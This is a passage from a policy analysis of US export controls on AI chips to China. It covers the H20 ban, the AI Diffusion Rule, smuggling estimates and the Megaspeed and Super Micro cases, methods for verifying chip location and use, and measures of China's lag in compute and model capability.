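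This kind of leverage applies only to future purchases, since a chip keeps working after its seller stops deliveries. It can still be considerable, because AI companies need far more computing power every year. ZTE's near-collapse showed how strong such leverage can be, but it also drove China to replace foreign technology. Washington can threaten to cut off supply only a few times before the other side finds another supplier, and talking about addiction on television encourages it to do so sooner. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remarks insulting and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

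The better version of this argument is Khan and Flynn's plan to sell China chips but not the machines for making them. The market access case for selling chips would then depend on withholding those machines, so someone who opposed controls on both chips and machines could not use the leverage argument.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

The H20 gave these arguments a practical test. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. Nvidia (2025) had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold chips and for parts it had promised to buy. Buyers who could get an H100 had little reason to want an H20. (The charge and the lost sales should not be added together, because the sales would have paid for much of the same stock.)

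The administration reversed the ban in July and announced in August that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of the proceeds. Critics pointed out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said later that month that the government had published no regulation implementing the arrangement, according to Fortune (2025).

Very few sales followed. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* reports about $60 million in H20 revenue under the new licences by January 2026, little more than 1% of what the company had earned from the chip in the weeks before the ban. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia at the end of July 2025 over suspected backdoors in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and officials then discouraged buyers from choosing the chip. In 2026 Beijing also restricted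 purchases of the much better H200.

Both sides cite this episode as evidence. Huang's supporters can say that Chinese companies were buying billions of dollars' worth of H20s until they learned from the ban that Washington might cut them off at any time. Allen's side can say that Beijing always meant to replace Nvidia, and that some of the last purchases were by companies stockpiling because they expected a ban. The timing supports Huang slightly, because Beijing tolerated the purchases before April and discouraged them after July. The episode is much stronger evidence for steady policy, because Washington lost the sales and warned China, and gained only a few months' delay in the delivery of a chip it then decided to allow.

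The episode also weakens every argument that depends on selling to China. Nvidia now needs Beijing's permission as well as an American licence, so lifting a control may bring in little revenue and win back few programmers.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Beijing has no such veto over what Poland or Malaysia buys, and the market-access case is stronger there. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips anywhere in the world. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) sets out how it divided countries into three groups:

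- The United States and a favoured group of close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could get chips under an exception, without applying for individual licences.
- China and other countries under a US arms embargo faced a presumption of denial.
- Everyone else faced a limit on the total number of chips the country could receive from 2025 to 2027.

That limit was 790 million TPP for each country, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS would presume approval until a country reached the limit, then refuse further applications. A government that gave security assurances could double its limit. A single buyer could also receive about 1,700 H100s a year under a separate exception for small orders.

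Large data-centre companies from the favoured group of countries could avoid the country limits by getting BIS to approve them in advance. In return, they had to keep at least three-quarters of their AI computing power inside that group and put no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. BIS was trying to stop the biggest clusters from moving to wherever electricity was cheapest.

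The rule offended many governments that considered themselves allies. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland, Portugal and Greece, were outside the favoured group. The European Commission replied that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The SIA complained that BIS had rushed the rule out without proper consultation and that the rule would hand markets to foreign competitors, and Nvidia called it a regulatory morass.

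Sacks also feared losing these markets to China. He judged the AI race largely by market share, and thought the United States would lose it if most of the world ran on Huawei's chips. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would install 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips, and Sacks took this as proof that the danger was already real. Her office withdrew the announcement almost immediately.

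But countries can buy from Huawei only if it makes enough chips. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei was offering customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand only a few thousand older Ascend chips, and had not closed a deal. The limits were also fairly generous for most countries. At the speeds used earlier, 50,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months. The limits mainly affected the few places that wanted enormous data centres, such as the Gulf states and Malaysia.

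Sacks's argument is stronger over the long term. A country that builds its first national data centre around Ascend will train its engineers on Huawei's software and may buy from Huawei again in 2030, when supply could be much less tight. A licensing system that makes friendly buyers wait or ranks them below their neighbours gives them a reason to try a second supplier, even one that can't yet offer much.

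BIS announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule and would write a new one. BIS took eighteen months to formally repeal the old rule. In the meantime, as Morrison Foerster notes, companies could not be sure which parts still applied. The November 2026 rule removed most of the old rule but kept an exception for companies that manufacture AI chips and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for those chips.

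The same rule introduced licences for five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, all of which had been in the middle group. The administration had dropped the Diffusion Rule because it drove customers away, but ended up restoring part of it for some of the fastest-growing markets. The new version sets no national limits on the number of chips, and its exemption for American data-centre companies protects their market share better than it protects Nvidia's sales to local data-centre companies.

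### The American AI exports programme

The administration has also tried to promote sales directly. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages for particular countries, including chips, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications. The government supports the packages it selects with diplomacy and federal loans and guarantees. The companies still need any export licences the law requires.

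Cheap loans could help in poorer countries, where Huawei won many telecommunications contracts with support from Chinese state banks. They help less with AI chips while Nvidia cannot meet demand, because a loan that helps Kenya buy scarce chips mostly diverts them from another customer. Such loans would matter more once supply catches up and Huawei has chips to export.

Buyers of complete packages also have to consider leverage. A foreign government that remembers the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models may buy the chips but run a Chinese open model instead of the American one. Nvidia would still make its sale, and the hardware would still satisfy Huang's first principle, but the United States would have sold the part of the package it controls least.

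## Checking where chips go and who uses them

An export licence governs a single sale, but the chip then stays in use for years on someone else's premises. All three rationales therefore depend on knowing what happens to chips after they ship, though for different reasons.

Denial fails if the rival can get enough chips without a licence, and compute governance fails if too many chips go uncounted, because a hidden cluster can train a model that no regulator knows about. The market-access case also needs enforcement, though less obviously, since Nvidia still earns money from a chip that ends up in China illegally and the chip's user still writes code for CUDA. The US government gains no leverage from a sale it doesn't know about, and when it suspects diversion it restricts lawful buyers too, as it did with five countries in November 2026. A seller that could prove where its chips were would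 therefore have a stronger case for being allowed to sell more.

### Following machines and following chips

Chipmaking machines are fairly easy to follow, because ASML delivers only a few hundred a year and its engineers return to service them.

Nvidia sells millions of AI chips a year and often doesn't know the final buyer. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some customers buy from Nvidia, others buy from server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and a few large distributors supply many small resellers around the world. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and can run for years without a visit from Nvidia.

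### Estimates of diversion

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024. Its central estimate was 140,000. The *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips entered China in the three months after the US government blocked the H20 in April 2025.

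SemiAnalysis gives a much higher total. Nanos and colleagues wrote in December 2026 that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts corresponds to roughly a million chips.

One way to check where chips go is to count those that leave the countries where they are made, then compare the total with the number in data centres that companies report outside China. For years, many more chips have left than those data centres account for. Part of the gap could have innocent causes, such as unreported data centres or chips in storage. Microsoft's chief executive said in late 2025 that his company had chips it could not plug in for lack of power.

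Nanos and colleagues support their estimate with trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China. The researchers explain that China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it was first shipped. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan and in Taiwan's as an export to Malaysia.

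The ratio of 75 is weak evidence of smuggling. It shows that most Taiwanese servers that reach China go through other countries, but the customs category includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell there. The ratio is large partly because Taiwan's direct shipments are small.

Prices are better evidence. Nanos and colleagues divide the value of the Indonesian and Malaysian trade by the number of units and get an average of $350,000 to $450,000. Suppose an ordinary server costs $15,000 and an AI server $500,000. For the average to be $400,000, AI servers must make up a share x of the units, where

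15,000 × (1 − x) + 500,000 × x = 400,000

This gives x ≈ 0.79, so AI servers would make up about four-fifths of the machines and over 99% of the value. The result would be less reliable if customs forms counted a whole rack of ordinary servers as one unit.

The price is better evidence of what the machines are than of where they ended up, since Malaysia and Indonesia have AI data centres of their own. Some AI servers in China are also legal, because Washington has licensed some H200s and weaker chips need no licence. But Nvidia's shipments to China of Hopper chips, which include the H200, were worth less than $0.9 billion in the quarter to July 2026, so licensed sales probably explain only a small part of the $11 billion or more of suspect trade that SemiAnalysis finds for the year.

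At $400,000 a server, $11 billion would buy about 27,500 servers with 220,000 chips, which would draw about 0.33 gigawatts. The public statistics account for only about a fifth of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest depends on data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers and on its belief that chips re-exported from the United States are the largest source. Even 220,000 chips, if they were no faster than H100s, could carry out seven training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once, each in a little over three months.

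### Megaspeed and Super Micro

The best-known suspected case of diversion is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. The *New York Times* reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) mentions documents showing $13.3 billion in Megaspeed contracts. Neither figure measures diversion, because contracts can include chips that never arrived or that stayed where they were supposed to be. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

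Huang had long denied that there was a problem, saying in May 2025, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He pointed out that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighs nearly two tonnes and that buyers watch themselves carefully, according to ChinaTechNews's *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). Nobody could carry a system that heavy by hand, but freight companies move heavier goods every day.

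On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had publicly admitted it. He also said that he had learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. When Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, he already knew that the government was investigating a large customer, which did not prove diversion but was a reason to avoid so flat a denial.

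Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with the export rules. His defence is that the company didn't know where the chips were going. According to Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what the government had told the company.

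Whether Nvidia broke the law could depend on those letters. Avellar and Grunewald explain that a chip company or server builder is not liable for what a reseller does unless it has "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert the goods. A company that sees warning signs must ask questions, and it may not protect itself by avoiding the answers. A foreign reseller is also liable, but US officials may need another government's help to see its records or arrest anyone.

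The largest criminal case concerns Super Micro, an American server builder. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three men affiliated with the company, including an executive and a senior employee, with illegally diverting American servers and AI technology to China. The charges involve servers and technology worth $2.5 billion, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). At $400,000 a server, that would be about 50,000 chips, as many as the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed most countries over three years. Prosecutors allege that the men also deceived inspectors who came to check on servers that had already gone to China.

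### Ten checks

Avellar and Grunewald set out ten checks that could be in use within about a year. BIS could carry them out itself, require exporters to do so, or rely on independent auditors. The table gives the ratings for each check.

| Check | What it verifies | Effectiveness | Maturity | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Location | Low | Relatively established | Low |
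| On-site inspection | Location | High | Established | High |
| Fixed video cameras | Location | Medium | Relatively established | Medium, during set-up |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Location | Medium | Relatively established | Medium |
| Random requests to return a chip | Location | High | New | Medium |
| Signal delay | Location | High | New | Low |
| Thorough customer checks | User | Medium | Established | Low |
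| Audits of customer checks | User | Medium | Relatively established | Low |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Use | Low | Relatively established | Low |
| Audits of compute supplied to each customer | Use | Medium | New | Medium |

A high effectiveness rating means that even a state-backed company would find the check hard to defeat. A low rating means that a moderately well-funded company could defeat it alone. The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgements and do not come from trials.

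The Super Micro case casts some doubt on the high rating for on-site inspections. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm the identity of the staff they meet, look for tampered labels and check that the machines run. A stronger test is to have a chip prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it, since a copied serial number would not pass.

Inspectors also need to know what they should find. BIS has records of what exporters shipped, but usually not of what each data centre holds today. Only foreign data centres with a special advance approval must keep inventories and report to BIS twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending that duty to other data centres.

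Nobody has to check every chip. If a share f of the chips at a site is missing, a random sample of n chips will include at least one missing chip with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a tenth of the chips are missing, an inspector who checks a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of detecting the loss. If only one in a hundred is missing, the chance falls to 26%, and the inspector would need to check about 300 chips to raise it to 95%. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect the loss of a large part of a cluster, but not small losses.

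Random return requests would let BIS check a sample of chips without sending an inspector. BIS would pick serial numbers from a registry and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to dispatch the chip to a US embassy or consulate. The short deadline would make it hard to bring back a chip that had been moved to another country. Removing a few chips would not disrupt a data centre much, since operators already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one fleet of 1,056 AI chips. But BIS has no such registry, and embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake chip.

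An auditor could check on chips by video, which is cheaper than a visit. The auditor could watch server racks through sealed cameras, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear material, or direct an employee who carries a camera around. The auditor would have to make unpredictable requests, because AI can now generate convincing live video.

All these checks work best at sites that a company has declared. In the 1980s the IAEA concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. Chip inspectors could make the same mistake if they visited only the addresses on licences, so they also need intelligence, trade data and reports from competitors.

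### Measuring distance by delay

A chip can help to prove its own location, because no signal travels faster than light. The check works like this:

1. BIS or the chip company sets up a trusted server, called a landmark, at a known place.
2. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, because the number is new each time.
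4. The landmark checks the signature, which shows which chip replied, and stops the clock.
5. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways. The limit is therefore

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 km away (200 km per millisecond × 10 milliseconds ÷ 2). It is probably much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and both the network and the chip take time to respond.

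Suppose a chip in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, replies to a landmark in nearby Singapore in 10 milliseconds. The closest part of China's main territory, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds, so the chip must be outside that territory. In Bangkok, a 10-millisecond reply would not rule out China, because the Chinese border is only a little over 800 km to the north. The limit for a landmark there would have to be about 8 milliseconds, and landmarks closer to the border would need even shorter limits.

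A fast answer shows that a chip is near, but a slow one may just mean that the network is busy. A sensible rule would therefore make the owner prove that the chip is near its registered address. A chip that stays slow or stops answering would prompt a video check or a visit.

The check can't locate a chip in a warehouse or on a ship, because the chip must be powered and connected. It therefore can't detect diversion on the way to the buyer until the chip fails to appear at its registered site. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that attackers could falsify the timing or take over a landmark. They propose more landmarks near high-risk countries and a central registry, so their high rating depends on a registry that does not yet exist.

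Cost is a minor obstacle. One estimate puts the software for the chips at under $1 million and the network of landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own.

### Checking users and uses

A forbidden customer can use a chip even if it stays at the location its licence specifies. Exporters already ask buyers for basic documents. In high-risk cases, Avellar and Grunewald want them to also identify a buyer's real owners and directors and check them against US blacklists. Commercial software can search company records for hidden links, but its results depend on the quality of those records.

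These checks happen before the sale, so they cannot detect a later change of owner or customer. They are also less useful while the Affiliates Rule is suspended, because finding that a listed company owns the buyer does not by itself stop the sale.

What a customer does with its chips is harder to establish. Comparing its declared use with its business can expose a small biology laboratory that orders thousands of chips, but not a front company that claims to be a cloud provider. An audit of compute goes further by calculating how much computation a customer has done. The cloud provider multiplies the peak speed of the customer's chips by their number, the time in use and the share of the peak they achieved. If the provider has no record of that share, it can estimate the figure from electricity use. An audit of one provider would still miss a customer that splits its work among several.

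The November 2026 rule limits capacity, which an operator can determine from its contracts. The operator must know what the chips are used for only when applying the exemption for recommender systems.

In a cooperative data centre, software can help identify what chips are being used for. Ansari cites classifiers that used signs such as power draw and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested them against customers who try to disguise their work, or published how often an inspector relying on electricity use alone would mistake a weather simulation for AI training.

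Avellar and Grunewald concede that checks on large customers would also miss dangerous uses that need little compute, such as some weapons research.

### Meters and limits inside the chip

A chip could also record its own use or stop working beyond a limit. Such mechanisms would matter most to compute governance, because an inspector could use them to learn how much training a cluster had done without reading anyone's code. Ansari compares three designs for these mechanisms.

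The cheapest way to monitor chip use would be to adapt counters already in the H100, which track operations, memory use and traffic between chips. Engineers added them to find faults, and anyone who controls the chip's low-level software can access them. They might therefore suit a cooperative cloud company, but not a government with reason to cheat.

In the second design, thousands of small security blocks across the chip would each hold an allowance that falls as the chip works. When the allowance ran out, the chip would need a new licence to continue. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand of them would use at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Protecting so many blocks from physical tampering would be harder than fitting them on the chip.

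The third design would put a separate processor in a sealed case with the AI chip, where it could monitor everything that goes in and out. One sealed case is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but the whole design then depends on that case. No one has published how much this design would slow the chip.

None of the three designs is ready to support a treaty, but Ansari argues that they don't have to be impossible to break. It may be enough for tampering to leave evidence, as it does with the IAEA's seals. That is a reasonable standard if inspectors can visit the chips, but it is of little use in countries that won't admit them.

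Location checks are much closer to use, so combining them with off-switches in one proposal makes the whole look less practical than it is.

### The Chip Security Act and its critics

Congress has focused on location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require location verification for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Verification techniques must be "feasible and appropriate," but the bill does not prescribe one. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options under the draft: inspections, company statements, or signals from the chip. The act's effects could vary widely with the method used, because a company's statement is much weaker evidence of location than a signed and timed reply from the chip.

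Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, removed the bill's last major obstacle in the Senate on 3 December 2026 by agreeing to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last one needed. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that the House draft includes all three. Neither chamber had passed the defence bill by 9 December.

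The SIA, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia has not confirmed his account. "Untested" is fair, since nobody has run such a system on millions of chips, but the H100 prototype and Nvidia's own product make "infeasible" hard to defend.

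Nvidia had a stronger objection to off-switches. In August 2025 it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could use them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). This objection applies much less to location checks, because a mechanism that only signs a number and returns it cannot switch anything off. But location checks do create a sensitive record of where the world's AI chips are, which someone would have to protect.

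China's objection may be harder to answer. When its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, it referred to American proposals for tracking and remote shutdown. Engineers can explain how a location check differs from a backdoor, but Beijing may not believe them, or may see an advantage in refusing to. A location requirement could then lose Nvidia lawful sales in China and give buyers elsewhere a reason to consider Huawei. Supporters of denial would care little about the lost Chinese sales. Supporters of market access would have to weigh both effects against the sales to Malaysia or the Gulf that Washington might allow if it could see where the chips were.

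Nvidia itself has moved towards tracking its chips. On 30 November 2026 it said that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence, a tool it introduced in 2025 to prove the identity and location of chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and supplies records for BIS audits. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery, and has created a chief compliance officer role. This is a real change, but 100,000 is a small share of the chips Nvidia has sold, and the announcement came the day before Huang faced questions in Congress.

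### Who would do the checking

BIS could not carry out all these checks itself. In 2023 it had one export control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australasia, according to researchers at the Center for a New American Security. In 2025 it had a budget of about $191 million to police every kind of controlled export, not just chips. The administration has asked for $450 million for fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not be enough, partly because BIS's computer systems are so old.

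They would therefore give much of the work to companies. Exporters would check their customers and upload the results to a BIS website, where software would compare them with licences and shipping records and refer anything unusual to an official. Signal-delay checks would run automatically, so BIS could reserve its inspectors for chips that had stopped responding.

An exporter that finds a problem with a buyer loses a sale, and Nvidia kept selling to Megaspeed after learning it was under investigation. Independent auditors would have less reason to ignore problems, but BIS has no system for accrediting them. If exporters choose and pay their own auditors, strict auditors may lose business to lenient ones. BIS would then need enough staff to repeat some audits itself, and the power to bar any auditor whose results it could not reproduce.

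## Measuring what the controls have done

Nobody can say exactly what the export controls have achieved while so many chips are missing from the records. Officials also have to decide what counts as an achievement, and the three rationales lead to different answers.

### What would count as success

Under the choke-point rationale, the controls should create a lasting gap between the United States and China. Researchers can look for that gap in the speed of each chip, in a country's total compute or in what its best models can do. Models matter most to a government that fears Chinese hacking tools or weapons research, but they depend on much besides the chips and chipmaking machines that BIS controls, so a gap in models may have other causes. If Chinese developers fall 14 months behind and then catch up within a year, the United States has gained some time but no lasting lead.

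Compute governance would succeed if regulators knew about every very large training run and could stop the dangerous ones. They could measure how close they are by the share of the world's AI chips whose location and user they can establish, and by the share of large runs that developers report in advance. How far China trails does not matter under this rationale.

Market access is usually measured by share of the world market, but its advocates mean several different markets. Sacks worried about whose chips other countries would use. Huang also wants programmers to keep writing for CUDA, and Nvidia could lose some of them even if it sold every chip it made.

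If ByteDance moved its work from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, China would probably end up with less compute, which is the only effect described here that anyone in Washington would count as a success. CUDA would also lose users, and American officials would know less about what ByteDance was training.

### Shares of the world's compute

One of Epoch AI's two estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute, in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), starts from the number of chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold. It then divides these chips among buyers using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and studies of large data centres. By this method, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies, and their share had been falling. The estimate leaves out smuggled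 chips.

The other method uses customs records to track chips shipped to each country, then adds the chips that country makes for itself. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses this method and reports that, as of October 2026, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

Smuggling could explain much of the difference between 5% and 10%. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. (An H100-equivalent is a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains.) Google's chips equal about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, so the total is about 20 million and 5% of it is 1 million. Adding the smuggled chips gives China

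- low estimate: 1.29 million ÷ 20 million ≈ 6%
- median: 1.66 million ÷ 20 million ≈ 8%
- high estimate: 2.6 million ÷ 20 million = 13%

China's measured share also depends on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data in gigawatts instead of operations and puts China's share at about 11%. The share is presumably higher in gigawatts because Chinese companies own older, less efficient chips that need more power for the same work.

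None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* describes that amount as unknown, because cloud companies don't publish it or, as far as the author knows, report it to the US government. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds.

It is therefore reasonable to estimate that about a tenth of the chips are in China and seven-tenths are in the United States, but these shares are a worse estimate of who uses them. The gap between the two countries' largest sites is wider. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

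The width of these ranges is itself a poor result for compute governance, since the high estimate of smuggled chips is more than five times the low one. Outsiders also know little about training. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimated that Moonshot AI used about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train Kimi K3. Moonshot had not disclosed how much text it trained the model on, so Cunningham used the figure for another company's model. The controls have probably limited Chinese training by making chips scarce, but they haven't made that training visible to outsiders, and they were never meant to limit American training.

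### The gap per chip

In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in speed between Nvidia's best chip and the best one it may export. They collected the specifications of Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025, calculated each chip's TPP and checked it against successive versions of the export rules. The fastest chip in their data is the B300, with a TPP of about 56,000.

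| Rules | Best exportable chip | Gap in TPP | Gap in TPP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 limits | H800 | 3.54 times | not given |
| Limits in force in 2025 | H20 | 23.6 times | 5.16 times |
| After approval of H200 sales | H200 | 3.54 times | 2.57 times |

These figures are calculated from data sheets and price lists, so they are precise, but they measure what the rules allow, not what Chinese companies have. BIS uses whichever number format gives a chip its highest TPP, which for the B300 is 4-bit. With the 8-bit and 16-bit numbers that developers mostly use for training, the B300's TPP is about 36,000, so the 23.6-fold gap falls to about 15-fold and the 3.54-fold gap to about 2.3-fold. TPP also excludes memory, and the H20's memory made it much better for inference than its TPP suggests.

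Del Sozzo and colleagues assume that the controls work and that no company beyond the controls' reach sells a comparable chip, but neither assumption holds completely. By their own account, the H200 is only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, so a Chinese company that could get a 910C was never 23.6 times behind.

Cunningham estimates that, in real use, one Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five Ascend chips in inference and eight to ten in training, where chips must constantly exchange updates and a single failure can delay thousands of them.

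A company can make up for slower chips by using more of them. The Chinese delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham estimates that the run used about 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and took about 33 days. LongCat performs about as well as the smaller American models. A training run on the scale of Kimi K3 would take 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips about 49 days, while the same number of GB300s could in theory finish it in five. Cunningham says DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training.

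### How many months behind

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score. Every leading model on it since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Converting test scores into a lag in months requires choosing a method. Suppose American models scored 40 in January and 50 in July, and a Chinese model scores 45 in October. The Chinese model is nine months behind the January model's release and three months behind the July model's. A line drawn between the two American models reaches 45 in April, which gives a lag of six months. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers fitted lines for this reason. All three methods rely on release dates, so they miss any model that a company has finished but not released.

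Many published figures are percentages, and these moved a great deal during 2026:

| Published | Compiled by | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| April | Stanford University | 2.7% |
| July, for June | Bloomberg Intelligence | 6% |
| October | Not stated | about 3% |
| December | Artificial Analysis | 65 points to 47, or 28% |

The Stanford figure comes from Caixin Global (2026). The Bloomberg figure comes from *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), which also reports that the gap had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year. The October figure comes from *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a newspaper owned by the Chinese state.

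Most of the jump to 28% probably comes from a change in the test. In late October, Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, revised its index to include more real software engineering, scientific research and unpublished questions. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reports that a Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old version dropped well down the list. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth. 祁, who runs an AI business in China, thinks the new version is fairer because companies now want models that can work alone for hours. On an easy test the best models all score near the top, so a small percentage gap can hide a large difference on hard work. Kimi K3 did poorly compared with the best closed models in government hacking tests, which supports this view.

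Outside estimates of how far Chinese models lag in 2026 range from about four to nine months, and DeepSeek's founder has given longer estimates. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This is indirect evidence about China, because Chinese developers make the best open models. In late November, Ahmed (2026) put the gap at up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Given the revised Artificial Analysis scores, the gap at the end of the year seems more likely to be closer to nine months than four.

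### Market share inside and outside China

American companies still dominate the world market for AI chips. Huawei produces less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

Nvidia had about 95% of AI chip sales in China in 2022. By April 2026, after the US government blocked Nvidia's H20, Huawei had become the largest source of new AI compute in China, measured by chips' rated speeds.

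By the market-access measure, American companies have so far lost most of one large market to the controls and little elsewhere. That doesn't refute Sacks, who warned about what other countries would buy once Huawei had chips to spare. Huang's concern about programmers has better support. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips in 2026, and it is writing software in its own programming language to depend less on CUDA, according to leaked minutes of a meeting with its investors.

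### DeepSeek's cheap model

The best-known evidence about the controls is still R1, a model released in January 2025 by DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund. R1 reasons at length before answering, and it came out about four months after OpenAI introduced the first model of this kind. A week after R1's release, on 27 January, the Nasdaq index fell 3.1% and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. The American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".

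DeepSeek had bought its chips when the rules allowed it. Allen and Goldston report that it trained an earlier model, released in May 2024, on A100s stockpiled before the October 2022 rules. It trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023.

The figure that alarmed investors was V3's training cost. DeepSeek's technical report multiplies the chip-hours by an assumed rent:

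2.788 million hours × $2 an hour ≈ $5.6 million

This figure covers only the final training run. The report says it excludes earlier research and failed experiments, and it also omits salaries and the price of the chips. At about $25,000 each, the 2,048 H800s would have cost some $50 million. That month, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. DeepSeek later disclosed that turning V3 into R1 cost a further $294,000, which also covers only chip time.

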